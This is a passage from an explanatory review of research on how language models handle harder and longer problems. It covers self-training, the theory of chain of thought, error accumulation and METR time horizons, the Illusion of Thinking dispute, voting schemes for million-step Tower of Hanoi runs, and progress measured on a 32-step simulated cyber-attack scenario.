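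Hard programming problems may not build on the easy ones. Longer problems in Mordig and colleagues' set of word problems mostly repeat the same kind of inference, but two programming problems may have nothing in common. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore created 1,012 sets of three related problems. In one set, the first problem is to find the smallest angle between two compass bearings, the second is to find the smallest sector that covers a whole list of bearings, and the third is to find that sector at every point in a network. The model solved more of the medium and hard training problems with these sets than with unrelated problems of similar difficulty, but the sets made little difference on other benchmarks.

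### Models that train on their own answers

If nobody can supply answers to hard problems, a model can train on answers it generates itself. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) first trains a model on easy problems, then has it answer slightly harder ones, trains it on those answers, and repeats the process with harder problems. In the reported experiments, models solved arithmetic, maze and string manipulation problems far beyond the original range of difficulty, without any change to the transformer's design. Pretrained models progressed faster.

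The method depends on filtering out wrong answers, which the researchers do by length and by majority vote. If three independent answers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will be right 97% of the time. But voting does not remove mistakes the model makes consistently. These mistakes enter the training data, and the next round builds on them, which can lead to what the paper calls an error avalanche. The researchers suggest adding even a weak checker to prevent this.

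Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tried both a mixture and a curriculum with self-training. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles with two to eight people and Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. Training then made the solutions it usually judged correct more likely, and those it usually judged wrong less likely. The table shows the best result for each schedule:

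| Training puzzles | Accuracy on all test puzzles | Accuracy with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| 2–5 people, mixed, one round | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| 2–3 people, one round | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| 2–3 people, two rounds | 43.3% | 20.3% |
| 2–3 people, three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 people | 44.8% | 20.6% |

The curriculum beat the mixture by 3.6 points, but it had two rounds of training and the mixture had one. Two rounds on the easiest puzzles came within 1.5 points of the curriculum, which is less than the standard deviation of either result. Most of the advantage could therefore come from the second round rather than the harder puzzles. This would also explain why Mordig and colleagues, who kept the number of updates equal, found no consistent benefit from a curriculum on the same kind of puzzle.

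Correct labels mattered more than the order of training. When Qi and colleagues replaced the model's judgements with the true answers, the curriculum reached 53.3%. A round of self-training followed by a round with true answers reached 53.2%, even though both rounds used only puzzles with two or three people.

Self-training stalls when a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A stricter filter makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer examples. When the share of favourable judgements required in the curriculum's second stage rose from 60% to 80%, final accuracy fell from 44.8% to 40.1%. A 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma started at 7.8% and got worse with three of the four filters that Qi and colleagues tried. Asking small models to criticise and revise their own solutions did not solve the problem, because they often turned correct solutions into wrong ones.

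A larger model evaluated its own solutions more accurately. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma reached 52.8% by revising its solutions, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. Self-training helped less when the training set consisted of mathematics and science problems that included proofs and other answers that are hard to check. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of 500 MATH problems by only 1.6 points.

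Even on the puzzles, self-training mostly made the model more reliable on the ones it could already solve. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed.

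## Can hard problems be solved one step at a time?

A hard problem can also become easier without further training. A person or a program splits it into parts that the model can already do, and the model works through them one at a time. This works only if the person or program finds a suitable way to split the problem and the model gets a long series of parts right.

### What written steps add in theory

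Suppose five cups stand in a row and a prompt lists several hundred swaps. Most people would find the final order by writing down the new order after every swap. A transformer that has to answer at once must process the whole list in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place the problems that such transformers can solve in a class called TC0. Fixed-depth circuits can solve the problems in this class if their gates can count how many inputs are switched on. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that the cups problem lies outside TC0. If they are right, no single transformer can answer it directly for lists of every length.

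With a chain of thought, the model can write the new order after each swap and read it back before the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that the benefit depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve the cups problem and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also cites this last result. In the proofs, the transformer imitates a simple computer and uses its own output as the memory.

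Feng and colleagues, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), reached a similar conclusion about school mathematics. To evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations directly, the size of a fixed-depth transformer would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's length, again assuming a standard conjecture. A transformer of constant size can solve both if it writes out the intermediate steps.

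These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, and they assume that every step is correct. Real models also fall short of what is theoretically possible without written steps. Adding a list of numbers is inside TC0, so a transformer could in principle do it without writing anything down. But in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up several numbers and give only their sum, and even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably handle more than six. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in writing, handled over 100.

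### Dividing the work among many small tasks

In least-to-most prompting, a model first breaks a problem into simpler ones and then solves them in order, with the earlier answers in its prompt. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google introduced the method in 2022 and tested it on SCAN, where commands such as "jump thrice" must be turned into sequences of actions. With 14 solved examples in the prompt, a GPT-3 model got at least 99% of the long commands right, compared with about 16% using an ordinary chain of thought. On the GSM8K math word problems, the gain was less than two percentage points. SCAN commands always break up in the same few ways, which the examples showed the model, while word problems are less regular. Zhou and colleagues also noted that examples of how to divide problems in one subject usually did not help in another.

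Factored cognition, a more ambitious proposal, holds that many workers can together solve a problem too hard for any one of them, with each doing a small piece and knowing little about the rest. If every piece is small enough for a person to check, people might be able to supervise an AI system on a problem they could not judge as a whole.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea on people. In one series of experiments, programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each and left notes for the next programmer, who had not seen the problem before. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes another series, in which participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The method caught some arguments for false claims because one of their steps looked implausible.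 But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

Part of the difficulty is that mistakes add up over several steps, as they do for a model. Participants who see only one step also lack context. They may think a quotation supports a claim because they can't read the next paragraph of the review, which would show otherwise.

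### How long a series of steps lasts

Sinha and colleagues calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of having made no mistake falls to s. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the answer is

steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, this gives about 69 steps at p = 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem slower than it is.

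Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons, replacing steps with minutes of human working time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

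The proposal predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so they were shorter than predicted for other models too. The proposal fitted people less well than agents. People succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which at a constant failure rate would mean 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

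In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve with one more constant, k:

P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and λ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The value of k was below 1 for every agent, usually around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

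The difference matters most for work that requires high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while k = 0.6 implies about half a minute. METR's curve, which fits slightly better, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the new curve does. Ord concludes that nobody knows the length of tasks that agents can complete with 99% reliability.

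### Does the failure rate really fall?

The fitted curves combine different tasks, which can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest, it will succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. Extending the 72% at a constant rate would give only 4% at ten hours, so the failure rate appears to have fallen, even though it is constant within every task. This happens because almost all of the agent's successes on ten-hour tasks come from the group with the ten-hour half-life.

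Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that it undermines Ord's later conclusion, because a curve that appears to show a falling failure rate could also come from tasks in which the rate is constant or rising.

Zhao's alternative is to look at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. In the example above, both chances are 56%. For the chances to match, the longer task must be more than twice as long if the failure rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

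In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which this test clearly showed a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the test pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The test treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour, which METR's data can't confirm. An apparent rise could instead mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. The paper is a new preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and that he then checked it. The paper casts doubt on a falling failure rate more than it supports a rising one.

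### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

More direct evidence comes from experiments that follow a model through one long task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table that paired common words with numbers. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the facts, so the model could fail only at carrying out the steps.

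All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers tested the skills separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers. Most of the difficulty came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

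Accuracy also fell as the conversation went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. To test whether the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a history without mistakes, so length alone had little effect on them. But their accuracy dropped as the share of mistakes rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

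A developer who measures p on the first few steps and applies the formula will therefore overestimate how long such a model can continue. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had rewarded these models for correct answers rather than likely continuations, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Ordinary models also did better when the researchers deleted old turns, which is possible here because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to check their earlier answers did not solve the problem, because the checking used up space and introduced new mistakes.

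The researchers also measured how many numbers reasoning models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it made about one mistake every 10,000 steps. All these models date from 2025, and the task is much simpler than most work that agents do.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

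In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as evidence that reasoning models don't really reason. The researchers tested models on puzzles whose size they could vary, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero, and giving them the solution method made little difference.

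A sudden fall to zero does not require a sudden failure of reasoning. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of chances to make a mistake. With a constant, independent error rate, the chance of a perfect solution would be:

| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
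| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation using a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels, so that a model could not recite a memorised solution. The prompt gave an exact rule for every move. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, in the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate.

Other critics objected to how Apple had scored the answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, argues that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could output. It also points out that some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, have no solution, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. The same models could write a program that prints the Hanoi moves when asked for one instead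 of a list of the moves.

These objections do not account for all of Apple's results. At ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,500 tokens, although a model may use many more while reasoning. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had a model produce the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so the output limit should not have mattered. The model still struggled at around eight disks. When they tested only solvable versions of the river puzzle, the model easily solved some with more than 100 pairs, which confirmed the critics' point about that puzzle.

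The comparison between the two puzzles also supports the critics' claim that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A model may be almost certain to get each move right in one puzzle but not in another, and you can't tell which from the length of the solution. Writing a correct program shows that a model knows the method, but anyone who needs the model to make the moves itself still needs it to make them reliably.

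### Voting on every move

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would have practically no chance of finishing without an error. The system prompts a model for one move at a time, and each prompt contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. Because no prompt includes the whole history, earlier reasoning can't confuse the model.

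The system also asks for each move several times and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that the right answer comes up with probability p and that there is only one wrong alternative, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. If every vote in it were reversed, the wrong answer would win, and that reversed sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The chance of choosing the wrong move is therefore

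error ≈ ((1 − p)/p)^k

when errors are rare. At p = 0.99, each additional vote in the required lead makes an error 99 times less likely. For k = 3 the error is about one in 970,000. That sounds negligible, but a run of over a million moves would contain about 1.1 such errors on average and would be perfect only 34% of the time. The chances for the full run are:

| Required lead (k) | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
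|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically zero | practically zero |
| 2 | practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.99, a 99% or higher chance of success would require k = 4 for a million steps and k = 6 for a billion. Voting works much less well when each prompt covers more steps. If each prompt asked for 100 moves, only 37% of the answers would be entirely right at p = 0.99, and it would take far more answers for one to gain the required lead.

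Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, because it offered the best balance of price and reliability. It made roughly one mistake in 1,000 moves, so they chose k = 3. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. In an early test that ran 10,000 positions twice, no position produced a mistake both times. But in the full run, some positions caused repeated mistakes more often than chance would predict, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused.

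Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly on their running totals. The model's earlier answers stayed in the conversation, so a mistake could affect every later vote. Giving each step its own prompt may therefore matter as much as the voting.

### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting can only amplify whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model gets a certain step right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of getting that step right to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

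*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of pieces have to change places. With n pieces on each side, it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13, far fewer than the million moves of the Hanoi run. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most moves, but from n = 12 it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Since each prompt contained only the current position, later moves could not repair such a mistake. Voting on single moves stopped working beyond n = 11.

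The method first takes several votes on the next move. If the votes disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system takes a vote on the current move using these plans. Planning ahead can expose a bad move because the move leads to a position from which the plan no longer works. This let o4-mini solve the puzzle up to n = 13. Splitting work into very small pieces therefore removes context that a model could use to notice a mistake.

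The difficult moves mostly differed from one model to another, which suggests that a vote among different models might be more accurate than a vote among copies of one. But a developer who measures only a model's average accuracy per step won't find out which moves are difficult.

### Who finds the steps

In both voting experiments, people had already solved the hardest part of the problem. The prompt contained the optimal strategy, and the researchers had decided what counted as one step and what information the next step needed. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. They note that models often suggest the same Hanoi strategy when nobody supplies it. But the puzzle is famous, and a short program can solve it with much less computation.

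Open problems usually come without such a plan. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem may not know which intermediate results would help, and finding them can be most of the work. A step can also be correct but useless, which may not become clear until many steps later. Voting would not help here, because separate attempts at a plan rarely match word for word, and the most common plan may not be a good one.

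Meyerson and colleagues propose having the model vote on how to divide a problem, as well. Some copies of the model suggest ways to split the problem in two, others vote on the suggestions, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but that problem, too, has a known breakdown, which children learn in school. They leave open whether some important problems have no such breakdown, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

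The theory of written steps has the same gap. It proves that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time procedure if it writes enough steps, but a person or the training process still has to supply the procedure.

### Partial progress on a 32-step task

Dividing a task into steps can also help forecasters, even when no model can finish the task. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute. With the same token limit, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run reached 22 steps. No model finished, so an all-or-nothing score would always have been zero.

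In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Counting only completed runs would have shown no progress before then, although the average number of steps completed had been rising for a year and a half.

Forecasting completed runs from the average is harder. If every step were equally difficult and a run ended at its first failure, an average of 9.8 steps would imply a success rate of about 91% per step and a 5% chance of finishing. An average of 22 would imply a 46% chance of finishing, somewhat above the 3 in 10 that the institute observed, though ten attempts are too few to distinguish the two rates. In practice, the steps differ in difficulty, and a single step that no model can do would keep the completion rate at zero even if the average rose. Allowing ten times as many tokens also raised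 the average by up to 59%. A rising average is therefore a sign that models are getting closer to finishing, but predicting when they will finish also requires looking at the steps where they stop.
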